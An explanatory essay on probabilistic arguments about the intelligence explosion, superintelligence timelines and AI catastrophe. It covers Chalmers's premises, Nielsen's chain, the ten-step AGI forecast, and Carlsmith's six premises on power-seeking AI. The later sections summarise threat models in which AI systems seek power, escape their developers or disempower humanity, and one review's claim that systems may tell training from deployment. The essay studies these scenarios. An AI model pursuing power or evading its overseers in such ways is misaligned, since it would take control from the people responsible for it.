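# Probabilistic reasoning about superintelligence and the technological singularity

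## The claims, and the probability theory they need

The technological singularity is a hypothetical transformation of the world by machines far more intelligent than people. It is usually described as the result of an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over the work of designing AI and each generation designs a better one, faster and faster, until the process reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans across nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has observed this, so people argue about it largely in terms of probabilities. They ask how likely human-level AI, which can do humans' intellectual work about as well as they do, is to arrive by a given date. They also ask how likely the feedback is to be strong enough if it does arrive, and how likely the outcome is to be terrible. People who seem to disagree about "the singularity" have often assigned probabilities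 to different claims, so this section sets out the claims before the arithmetic.

### Good, Vinge and Chalmers

The standard form of the argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

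"Unquestionably" is an odd word for Good to use, because he defined reasoning as "logic plus probability" and held that a rational person weighs prior probabilities and evidence in every practical inference. By his own account, this view put him in a minority among statisticians. In the paper's conclusions, which he labelled as mainly his own opinions, he judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. He therefore gave its arrival by then a probability above one half, but gave an explosion after arrival a probability close to 1. He valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times one estimate of what J. M. Keynes had been worth to the world, but added that "the sign is uncertain", since the human race might become redundant.

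The machine had not been built by the end of the century, which counts against Good's judgement about when it would arrive, though even a well-calibrated forecaster will be wrong nearly half the time about claims they consider only slightly more likely than not. This is not evidence for or against his other judgement, which only concerns what happens once the machine exists.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the idea its popular name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) started from the steady growth of computer hardware and expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected this intelligence to speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. Vinge called this the Singularity, a point where "our models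 must be discarded", and saw human extinction as one possible outcome. John von Neumann had used the word "singularity" decades earlier, but for ordinary technological progress.

Vinge counted several routes to that first step: AI proper, computer networks that "wake up", very intimate links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He took the number of routes as a reason for confidence, but it is a weaker reason than it looks because, by his own account, the first three depend largely on hardware, and a stall in hardware would block all three. In the stall he described, single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the machines of the early 1990s could be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, the hardware curves level off, and the runaway never begins. He did not take seriously the idea that people might decide to stop, because he thought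 every advance in automation brings so large a competitive advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first.

The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that a critic would have to say which part was wrong. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs roughly like this:

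1. AI will arrive before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore AI++ will arrive before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers conservatively defines "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades, so the conclusion allows a few centuries in all. His own credence (his degree of belief, as a number from 0 to 1) in human-level AI before 2100 was "somewhere over one-half", though he would have been surprised to see it within three decades of writing. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest, or a deliberate ban. Chalmers does not count everything that might prevent superintelligence as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion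 nearly empty.

He gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine and people will eventually be able to emulate it. The other is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should produce it faster. He supports the second premise by arguing that people will probably reach AI by a method they can extend, such as machine learning, and that extending it gives AI+.

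The intelligence explosion depends on the third premise, where Chalmers fills a gap in Good's argument. Even if every machine can design a better one, the improvements may add up to little. If the first generation is 10% more intelligent than its makers, and the percentage gain halves with each later generation, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level. If each generation gains a full 10%, intelligence increases a hundredfold in forty-nine generations. To get the second pattern, Chalmers needs what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument.

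A parody makes the same point. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers passes it on from a teacher in one of his audiences. A superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is one of the things teachers do, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Hardly anyone will believe this. Perhaps nobody can train a superteacher, and a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who teach 10% better. AI design may well differ from teaching on both counts, but showing that it does requires evidence about AI design, which Good's wording does not provide.

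### Five claims that need a probability

Chalmers notes three senses of "singularity": a loose one (technology changes ever faster, with unpredictable results), a very strict one (speed and intelligence go to infinity) and a core one, which is Good's intelligence explosion. The strict sense comes from assuming that hardware also gets faster. If the AIs doing the research double their own speed every two years of their own working time, the doublings take two calendar years, then one, then six months, and infinitely many of them fit into four years. Physics presumably rules out the infinity. Using "intelligence explosion" for the process and "singularity" for the transformation of the world that would follow from it is clearer, because one could happen without the other.

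With that settled, the story comes apart into five claims:

1. **Human-level AI arrives by some date.** Without the date the claim is close to untestable, and without a definition of "human-level" two forecasters may be dating different events.
2. **Machines improve machines.** AI systems take over the design of AI systems and do it better than people did.
3. **The improvement accelerates instead of fading.** This is where the proportionality thesis does its work.
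4. **The world changes radically.** Chalmers points out that a capacity which amplifies itself, such as programming skill, might have little connection with the capacities people care about, such as doing science or making peace.
5. **The outcome is catastrophic.** Good's docility proviso belongs here, and so does Vinge's remark about extinction.

Each claim except the last mostly presupposes the ones before it. AI could do terrible harm without an intelligence explosion, so a person's overall credence in catastrophe has to include that possibility.

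The third claim is the hardest to word. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2022) says any singularity hypothesis must identify a quantity, claim that its growth accelerates, and claim that this growth results in a discontinuity in human history. "Accelerating" is ambiguous. A quantity that grows 2% a year accelerates in absolute terms, because it adds more each year than the year before, but it takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, which is too slow to call an explosion. The choice of scale matters too. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works for one measure of intelligence, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, for which it fails. So a probability that "intelligence explodes" means little unless the person giving it specifies what is growing, on what scale, how fast and for how long.

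Thorstad grants human-level AI for the sake of argument and disputes only the growth that is supposed to follow. Ideas get harder to find. For example, the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to fewer than one in the 2000s. Bottlenecks also limit growth. If nine-tenths of a process can go arbitrarily fast and one-tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. Physical limits constrain growth too, and exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear gains in tasks such as chess and weather prediction. Thorstad finds only one observation in Chalmers to support the proportionality thesis, which is that the modest gap between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. That observation comes from the very start of computing,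 when easy discoveries remained to be made, and it conflates intelligence with skill at design. Thorstad concludes that "very low credence" is appropriate until better evidence turns up.

The criticism of the Turing example seems right. The scope of the remaining criticism depends on which version of the third claim is meant. Thorstad argues against growth sustained until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he allows that diminishing returns may do little to stop research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" past current knowledge. Falling research productivity alone also doesn't rule out an explosion, because the supply of researchers would grow too, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Thorstad also doesn't say how low "very low" is. Chalmers thinks that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having at least a hundred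 people think hard about it, and someone could consistently accept both positions.

### What uncertain premises guarantee

Chalmers's argument is deductively valid, meaning that if the premises are all true, the conclusion must be true. Nobody is certain of the premises, though, so the argument can only establish a probability for the conclusion.

If someone has a credence of 0.6 that human-level AI will arrive before 2100, this means roughly that they would think 60 pence a fair price for a ticket that pays a pound if it does. They must then have a credence of 0.4 that it will arrive later or never.

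In a valid argument, the probabilities of the premises set a minimum probability for the conclusion. The conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, so the probability that it is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. If each of Chalmers's three premises has a probability of 0.9, that sum is 0.3, and the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.7. If each premise has a probability of 0.6, the sum is 1.2 and the minimum is zero, so the argument guarantees nothing about the conclusion's probability even though it is valid and each premise is more likely than not.

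The argument gives only a lower bound on the probability of its conclusion, because superintelligence might arrive by a path the premises leave out. Both sides of this debate tend to overlook that refuting the second premise removes a reason to believe the conclusion but does not show that the conclusion is improbable.

Forecasting uses the conditional probability P(B|A), which is the probability of B on the supposition that A is true. This can differ greatly from the probability of the logician's plain "if A then B", which counts as true whenever A is false. For example, a sceptic might give human-level AI this century a probability of 0.1, and superintelligence a probability of 0.2 if human-level AI does arrive. The plain conditional is true in the 0.9 of cases where human-level AI doesn't arrive and in a fifth of the rest, so its probability is 0.92. The sceptic can therefore accept the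 premise at 92% while believing that human-level AI would most likely not lead to superintelligence.

Conditional probabilities combine by the chain rule:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A)

For a third claim C, the product gains another factor, P(C|A and B), and so on for later claims. Each factor is conditional on all the earlier claims being true. Multiplying stand-alone probabilities instead is a mistake unless the claims are independent. These claims plainly aren't, because a world in which machines have just overtaken people at AI research is already a rather unusual one.

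The chain rule also shows how much the qualifier "absent defeaters" weakens the conclusion. Suppose the three premises give superintelligence a probability of 0.7 if no defeater occurs, and the probability of no defeater is 0.6. The argument then guarantees only that the probability of superintelligence is at least 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Chalmers gives no figure for the probability of no defeater. He says only that it is far from obvious that there will be defeaters, and that the most likely ones are motivational, meaning that people or the machines decline to go on. Vinge thought such restraint was hopeless. Two people who agree on every premise about machines could therefore publish very different forecasts because they disagree about what governments and companies will do.

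### Changing the number, and spreading it over dates

Evidence moves a credence by Bayes' rule, which is simplest in odds. A credence of 0.2 is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

The state of AI in late 2026 provides a test case. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. It also reports no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

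Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 4 that AI-driven improvement will accelerate rather than fade. If they judge the first report twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, their odds become 2 to 4, a credence of one third. If they then judge the second report, given the first, half as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, their odds return to 1 to 4. These ratios are invented, and the real dispute is over what they should be. Someone who expects the pace to jump only after the last human bottleneck is removed would judge both reports about equally probable either way, so their odds would barely change.

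No evidence can change a credence of exactly zero, since zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero. According to an article in Gizmodo, Good gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could learn from any new evidence.

A full forecast of when something will happen spreads probability over all the years and gives some to "never". Early forecasts in this field often named a single year. Chalmers lists Ray Kurzweil's 2030 for human-level AI and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2021 for a singularity, a date Yudkowsky later stopped endorsing. Vinge's window from 2005 to 2030 is better, though he did not say how confident he was in it.

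Chalmers's two remarks about timing are enough to sketch a probability distribution for the arrival of human-level AI. If we take "surprised" within three decades to mean a probability of 0.1 by 2040, and "somewhere over one-half" to mean 0.6 by 2100, then 0.5 falls between 2040 and 2100, and 0.4 is left for later or never. If the 0.5 is spread evenly over those years, the median is 2088. Quoting only the median would hide the 0.1 probability of human-level AI by 2040 and the 0.4 probability of none by 2100.

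## Multiplying the steps of the argument

To apply the chain rule to a story about the future, a forecaster lists the steps the conclusion needs, estimates a conditional probability for each, and multiplies them. People like the method because they can often make a sensible estimate for a single step when they can't for the whole story. Its weakness is that the forecaster also chooses the steps, and the same story can be divided in more than one way.

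### Nielsen's reasonable person

Michael Nielsen, a researcher in quantum computing, had met intelligent people who were certain that the singularity was nonsense, and others who were just as certain that it should be one of humanity's central concerns. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* he asked what range of probabilities someone could defend. He took three events from Vinge's essay:

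- A: people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years.
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence, and soon far exceed human beings.
- C: this transforms the world so thoroughly that it becomes unrecognisable.

His equation is:

P(C) = P(C|B) × P(B|A) × P(A)

P(C|B) equals P(C|A and B) because B cannot happen without A. By Nielsen's definitions, C cannot happen without B either, so his estimate does not count the impact of machines with only human intelligence. One of his commenters pointed out that much of the impact might come from such machines, because they would be software that people could copy and speed up. Nielsen agreed that such a world would be remarkable.

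He then gave each factor a range instead of a single value. The wide ranges cover the estimates of everyone he would call reasonable, and the moderate ones cover the estimates of people with less extreme views.

| | Human-level AI | Rapid self-improvement, given human-level AI | Transformed world, given self-improvement | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide range, bottom | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
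| Wide range, top | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 73% |
| Moderate range, bottom | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.2% |
| Moderate range, top | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 51% |

The ranges reflect a concern about overconfidence. In a 1960 experiment, people who said they were 100% certain they could spell a word were right only 80% of the time. Nielsen thinks that even leading experts understand neither the brain nor AI well, so anyone who gives human-level AI a probability of 0.01 is claiming an insight into human thought that nobody has. Choosing 0.99 means claiming to know that there are no serious obstacles ahead, and ignoring a chance of at least a few percent that civilisation suffers a major regression within the century.

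Nielsen found the 0.2% striking. Even someone at the bottom of every range gives the singularity a one in 500 chance, which is too high to dismiss. This is a fairly good reply to people who say "it's all nonsense", but it is much weaker evidence of the actual probability, because the ranges are Nielsen's own judgement and multiplying them doesn't make them better founded.

A reader worried that the same reasoning would give a non-negligible probability to anything we know little about, such as Bertrand Russell's teapot in space. Nielsen replied that we know a lot about whether a teapot is orbiting Saturn. Very few spacecraft have gone there, their designers had tight weight limits, and someone would have noticed a teapot aboard. That seems right, but it means the lower limits hold only if we have no comparable knowledge about AI. Thorstad points to falling research productivity and bottlenecks,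 and would say that we do have such knowledge, at least about B.

### Splitting a step in two

The most persistent objection in Nielsen's comments concerned the number of steps. An anonymous reader proposed an extra one between B and C, call it B′: the superhuman machines care about humanity and the physical world at all, instead of withdrawing into virtual worlds of their own. Nielsen answered that this changes nothing. If C requires B′, and B′ requires B, then

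P(C|B) = P(C|B′) × P(B′|B)

is an identity, as certain as any in algebra. The reader replied that Nielsen's way of choosing ranges would give each of the two new factors 0.2 to 0.9, so P(C|B) would now run from 0.04 to 0.81. If we put that back into the full calculation, the bottom of the wide range falls from 0.2% to 0.04% and the top from 73% to 66%, although nobody has learned anything about machines.

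Both of them have a point. The identity limits which combinations of probabilities a person can hold, but the ranges don't come from it. The reader's example shows that a range which suits a whole step can't also suit its parts. If 0.1 is the lowest reasonable probability for A, and A divides into three equally probable parts, then the lowest reasonable probability for each part is about 0.46, because 0.46³ is about 0.1. The more parts someone divides a story into, the closer to 1 most of their probabilities have to be.

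Nielsen used the identity as a test. If someone adds four steps after the invention of human-level machines, such as their owners letting them run freely, and gives each a probability of 0.5, the four together have a probability of 1 in 16. This person therefore believes that people who build such machines will almost certainly keep them restricted. Nielsen could find virtually no important technology that had been restricted for long. The reader offered nuclear weapons, which is a fair example, though a machine that anyone can copy is harder to guard than a warhead. The reader's longest chain had separate steps for inventing the software, building the hardware, putting the two together, escaping legal restrictions and letting the program run long enough. With sceptical values throughout, it implied that a workable design for AI would go unused 99% of the time.

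Readers can check any long chain of reasoning by multiplying the probabilities of a few neighbouring steps, stating the result in a plain sentence, and asking whether they believe it.

### Ten steps to less than 1%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, applied the method to a longer list of steps and got a far lower number. They wrote it for a contest held by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as something like AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They call this "transformative AGI" and stress how high the bar is. Neither an expensive superhuman system nor a cheap one with uneven abilities would meet it. Their figure is therefore not an estimate of Nielsen's A, which has no condition about cost.

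| Step | Probability, given the steps before | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Industry invents cheap, good robots and makes them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Industry massively scales up chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail the process | 70% | 0.74% |
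| Delay caused by AI itself does not | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depression does not | 95% | 0.40% |

Wars and pandemics have little effect on the result. The five technical steps multiply to about 1.1%, and the five possible derailments only reduce that to 0.4%. The cost step lowers the result the most. Setting its probability to 100% and leaving the others unchanged would raise the result to 2.5%.

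The derailments also make it hard to interpret the probabilities as conditional. If the first five steps have happened by 2043, nothing is left to derail, so the last five probabilities should all be 1. The calculation makes sense only if each of the first five steps means "this would happen if nothing derailed it". The steps then resemble Chalmers's premises, which hold "absent defeaters", and the last five rows supply a number Chalmers declined to give, the probability that no defeater occurs.

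Allyn-Feuer and Sanders get 41% when they apply the same framework to the year 2100, which shows that multiplying ten steps does not have to produce a tiny probability. Moving the deadline from 2043 to 2100 raises the average probability of a step from about 58% to about 91%. These averages are geometric means, the natural average for numbers that are multiplied together.

The harshest criticism came in a long comment on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, the post about the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site used by many people worried about AI. The critic called the case "very unnecessarily conjunctive", meaning that it required success on every item when success on some could make up for failure on others. If five independent quantities each vary symmetrically around an average, the probability that their sum is above average is one half, because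 a high value in one can offset a low value in another. Requiring all five to be above average lowers the probability to one half to the fifth power, or about 3%. In the same way, very efficient software could make up for expensive chips.

A co-author replied that the paper multiplies probabilities that are each conditional on the earlier steps, and that some of these are far higher than the unconditional probabilities would be. This is correct but addresses a different objection from the critic's. In the critic's example the five quantities are independent, so the conditional probabilities are also one half and the product is still 3%. Conditioning accounts for steps that make each other more likely, but not for outcomes that satisfy the conclusion without satisfying every step.

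How much this weakens the paper's argument depends on how the paper words its steps. The cost step allows software and hardware gains to combine, and after reading further, the critic withdrew part of the objection because the paper does discuss AI much more efficient than a brain. The critic then wondered what the 60% and 40% in the first two rows were for, if the third row already included the possibility of very good algorithms. The author replied that the 60% is the probability that, by 2043, there will be algorithms that can learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing.

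They also disagreed about how fast machines can learn. The critic pointed out that developers can run tens of thousands of copies of a system in parallel, so a skill that takes a person ten years could take a machine much less time. The author accepted this for games such as Go, where a computer can simulate the game and score the result with little computation. Driving is different because simulations are imperfect and learning from real collisions is expensive, so companies have had to send out fleets of cars and pay people to supervise them. The author expected many tasks to be more like driving.

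The dispute most relevant to an intelligence explosion is about research. The critic argued that AI could learn to do R&D well before it mastered physical work, and that an "explosion of automated R&D" would then drive the automation of physical work. If so, success in the first row should greatly raise the probabilities in the rows for cost, robots and chips. The author agreed that AI able to do research more cheaply than people could be a huge accelerant, but said that the conditional figures already allow for it. In another exchange about *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, the authors said that their 46% for chips and power would be much lower without the earlier steps. They did therefore condition on earlier success, but whether they conditioned enough depends on how AI research works, which can't be settled by multiplying the probabilities.

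The author also remarked that the product is so small precisely because the forecasters are uncertain about each step. Nielsen had argued that very low probabilities are usually a sign of overconfidence. Here two people are unsure about each of ten steps and end up 99.6% confident that transformative AGI will not arrive by 2043. This is coherent, since anyone unsure of each of ten coin tosses should be very confident that they won't all land heads. But uncertainty about the steps justifies that confidence only if the conclusion requires all ten.

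### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, applied the method to catastrophe. He was working at Open Philanthropy, and his argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. And they understand reasonably well what gaining power over people would let them do. His premises, with his credence in each given the earlier ones, are roughly these:

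1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but which look attractive enough to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage: 65%.
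5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40%.
6. That is an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly the destruction of humanity's long-term potential: 95%.

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith reports as about 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes from power-seeking AI that don't fit every premise. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Raising the two 40% premises to 57% each would bring the product above 10%.

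None of the premises mentions an intelligence explosion. Carlsmith says he puts less emphasis than some writers on very rapid growth in capabilities. Such growth is relevant mainly to premise 5, because faster improvement in AI leaves people less time to notice and correct failures.

As with Nielsen's chain, multiplying only some of the premises gives claims that a reader can judge separately. Premises 1 to 4 imply a probability of about 13.5% that misaligned AI does more than a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. Premises 2 to 6 imply that if people can build such systems by 2070, the probability of a resulting existential catastrophe by then is about 8%. A reader who finds either number absurd can look for the premise responsible.

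Carlsmith gives reasons for and against the premises that matter most. On premise 3, he thinks it is hard to control a system's objectives when developers select it for its measurable behaviour and do not directly understand what it is aiming at. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and testing, regulation and liability should discourage people from deploying dangerous ones. On premise 4, he expects some developers to be reckless and others to feel pressure to keep up, but he also expects a good number of smaller accidents first, which people might respond to. On premise 5, he notes that a trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and that damage of that size falls far short of the loss of all human control.

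He does not claim the figures are precise. With his low and high estimates for the premises, the answer ranges from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he is thinking about. He gives numbers because a phrase like "significant risk" would be even less informative.

The argument also does not have to be divided into six premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps its claims onto Carlsmith's but cautions that the two lists are closely related, not identical. Its list includes a separate claim that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

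Other people have assigned their own probabilities to Carlsmith's premises, and their results differ enormously. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, put the overall probability above 77% in his review of the report. Thorstad, in his own review, put it at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Across the six premises, these results imply an average probability of about 96% per premise for Soares and about 8% for Thorstad, compared with 61% for Carlsmith.

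Their criticisms would move the estimate in opposite directions. Soares thinks that aligning such systems is much harder than Carlsmith allows, and that people are much less likely to recover after things start to go wrong. Thorstad thinks the report argues too little for its middle premises, especially for the step from power being useful for many goals to real systems pursuing it far enough to disempower humanity. Breaking the argument into steps doesn't help decide between them, but it does show that they disagree mainly about how AI systems and the people around them will behave. Most of their disagreement would remain even if they agreed on when AI will arrive.

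### Products that are too low and stories that seem too likely

Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute, named the standard objection to long chains the "multiple-stage fallacy". He argues that people make three mistakes. They call their probabilities conditional without really imagining a world in which the earlier steps have come true. They are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 1, so each extra step lowers the final probability. And they forget that the conclusion might come true without some of the steps.

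His main example is a forecast by Nate Silver, the election forecaster, who in August 2015 listed six hurdles that Donald Trump would have to clear to win the Republican nomination. With a 50% chance of clearing each one, Trump's chance of winning the nomination came to about 2%. He won it the following year. One surprise does not prove that 2% was wrong, but the reasoning was suspect. A candidate who had cleared the first three hurdles would have shown that the usual rules didn't apply to him, so his chance of clearing the fourth would have been much better than 50%.

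The result is very sensitive to the probability assigned to each step. Ten steps at 0.7 each give 2.8%, while ten at 0.95 give about 60%, roughly twenty times as much. Both 0.7 and 0.95 could be described as "probably", and few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between them on a question about 2043.

A made-up case shows what failing to update does. Suppose there are two possibilities, equally likely. Either AI is an easy problem, and each of ten steps has a probability of 0.9, or it is a hard problem, and each has a probability of 0.5. Considered on its own, every step has a probability of 0.7, so someone who ignores the connection between the steps gets 2.8%. The correct calculation works out each world separately:

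½ × 0.9¹⁰ + ½ × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 17.5%

This is six times as high. The chain rule gives the same answer if the forecaster updates properly. Success at the first step is evidence that the problem is easy, so the probability of success at the second step rises from 0.70 to about 0.76. By the tenth step, nine successes have made it almost certain that the problem is easy, and the probability of success is close to 0.9.

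Dependence between steps can also lower the probability of later steps, which people who cite the fallacy tend to leave out. A reply to comments on the ten-step paper gives an example. If AGI is developed in 2038, only five years remain to train it to do nearly every human job before the 2043 deadline. If we learn only that the first step succeeded by 2043, it may have succeeded late, and this lowers the probability of the steps that take time. A forecaster who updates carefully might raise the probabilities of some steps and lower those of others.

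Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the charge. In their paper, they ask "Is our framework a trick?" and discuss parallel paths, conditional probabilities and Silver's forecast. Carlsmith lists the same three dangers. He added an appendix that restates his argument with fewer premises and gives versions framed around whether we will be fine instead of whether we are doomed. He tried to keep his probabilities consistent across them, but he doubted that this helped much, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

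Ignoring the steps and trusting an overall impression avoids the multiple-stage fallacy, but overall impressions can be wrong too. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described one such error, the "conjunction fallacy", in a 1983 paper. They told people about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. Most people judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Professional forecasters made the same kind of mistake. Tversky and Kahneman asked some of them to estimate the probability of a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and others the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave the higher probability.

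Stories about superintelligence are long and detailed, and each detail makes them easier to picture. Carlsmith's own argument seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and he noted that he discusses it mostly with people who already worry about AI. Writing out the steps protects against being carried along by a vivid story because it makes the reader notice how much has to happen.

The two fallacies don't cancel out, because they affect different ways of thinking. Someone is likely to give a story too much probability when hearing it as a whole, and too little when breaking it into steps and multiplying. One of Nielsen's commenters concluded that if people make the same kind of error at every step, adding steps only makes the estimate worse, so it is better to ask for the final probability directly. Carlsmith replies to this sort of argument that biases in one method do not make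 another preferable, and that some outcomes really do depend on many steps going a certain way. It is sensible to use both methods. If the direct guess is 20% and the product is 0.4%, at least one of them is wrong, and the check on neighbouring steps is a good way to find out which.

### More than one route

Yudkowsky's third charge, about routes that skip steps, has an argument of its own behind it. A conjunctive argument needs every step to hold. A disjunctive argument needs only one of several routes to work, so extra items on the list raise the probability. If the routes are independent, then:

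P(at least one works) = 1 − P(all of them fail)

Five independent routes with a probability of 10% each give 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

Kaj Sotala made this kind of case in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018). He argues that there are substitutes for each part of the familiar story in which a single AI improves itself very quickly, escapes from its developers and overpowers everyone else. In his view, critics who attack one part, often the rapid self-improvement, therefore can't conclude that the danger has gone. An AI might never need to escape, because its owners might release it for profit or to keep up with competitors. Several systems might gain power together, or people might hand over control gradually. An AI might also do catastrophic damage without being able to overpower everyone.

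Carlsmith accepts the general point and treats his 5% as a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, because some routes to catastrophe don't require all of his premises. Someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a system that lacks one of his three properties might seek power anyway. He thinks these routes add little, since he would feel "a *lot* less worried" if he learned that one of his premises was false. Sotala's argument suggests that alternative routes add more, but the essay assigns them no probabilities, so it is unclear how much more.

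Disjunctive arguments can make an outcome look too likely when the routes to it are not independent. If all five routes depend on the same thing, such as AI systems being able to plan over long periods, they may all work or fail together, and the probability is then 10% rather than 41%. Vinge's routes to greater-than-human intelligence had this problem, since most of them depended on hardware. A writer can also make almost anything look likely by inventing more routes and giving each a few percent, or unlikely by inventing more obstacles.

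Soares goes further than Sotala in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), saying that survival, rather than catastrophe, is the outcome that needs many things to go right. Researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment, the organisation that builds the AI has to use the solution properly, and the wider world has to be in a state where this is enough. If each of these has a 50% probability given the ones before it, the probability of survival is 12.5%.

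Carlsmith's and Soares's lists can't both be complete descriptions of the same future with those sorts of probabilities in them. Carlsmith lists six things that must all happen for there to be a catastrophe, so humanity escapes if any one of them fails, whereas Soares lists several things that humanity needs in order to survive, and missing any of them is fatal. Logic allows either form, because "all of these happen" is the denial of "at least one of these doesn't". Carlsmith and Soares disagree about what happens when nobody does anything special. Carlsmith thinks developers have ordinary commercial and legal reasons to avoid disasters, and that people will correct many failures as they appear. Soares thinks a sufficiently capable AI is dangerous unless someone has succeeded at something very difficult. A reader has to settle that question before choosing a list, and the length of a list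 isn't evidence for either view.

### Distributions in place of single numbers

Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40% raises the question of how to handle uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Froolow, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, addressed this question in *"Dissolving" AI Risk* (2022). He kept Carlsmith's six steps but replaced each single probability with a distribution built from other people's estimates. He then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a probability for each step at random from its distribution, multiplies the six, records the result, and repeats this many times.

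The estimated risk varies widely between runs. Most runs include at least one low factor, which is enough to make the whole product small, but in a few runs all the factors are high and so is the risk. Froolow concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, but might live in one where it is high. His headline figure was about 1.6%, well below many other estimates in the field.

The title refers to *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, in which Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord applied the same technique to the question of why we see no aliens. Astronomers had multiplied best guesses for the number of stars, the fraction with planets, the chance of life and so on, and had often got a large number of civilisations. When Sandberg, Drexler and Ord replaced the best guesses with distributions, they found a substantial probability that we are alone, even when the average number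 of civilisations was high.

The technique does less for AI risk. The probability that we are alone depends on one end of the distribution of a count, so the shape of the distribution matters, whereas a forecast of catastrophe is the probability of a single event. If someone finds it equally plausible that this probability is 1% or 41%, their credence in a catastrophe is the ordinary average, 21%. When the draws for the different steps are independent, the ordinary average of the products equals the product of the averages, so the simulation gives the same number as multiplying the average probability for each step.

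Suppose that in the ten-step example each step's probability is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5, and the computer draws each one separately. The average product is 2.8%, the same as for ten steps at 0.7, but the median is 1.8%, because a few runs with high products pull up the average. Froolow's headline figure is low partly because he summarised the results with a geometric mean of the odds, which gives those high-risk runs less weight than an ordinary average does. There are arguments for combining different experts' opinions that way. But one person deciding what odds to accept on a catastrophe should give the high-risk runs their full weight.

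The simulation does show how the risk is distributed across possible worlds. If most of the total risk comes from a minority of worlds in which every step is likely, finding out which kind of world we live in is very valuable, and a single figure such as 5% does not show this.

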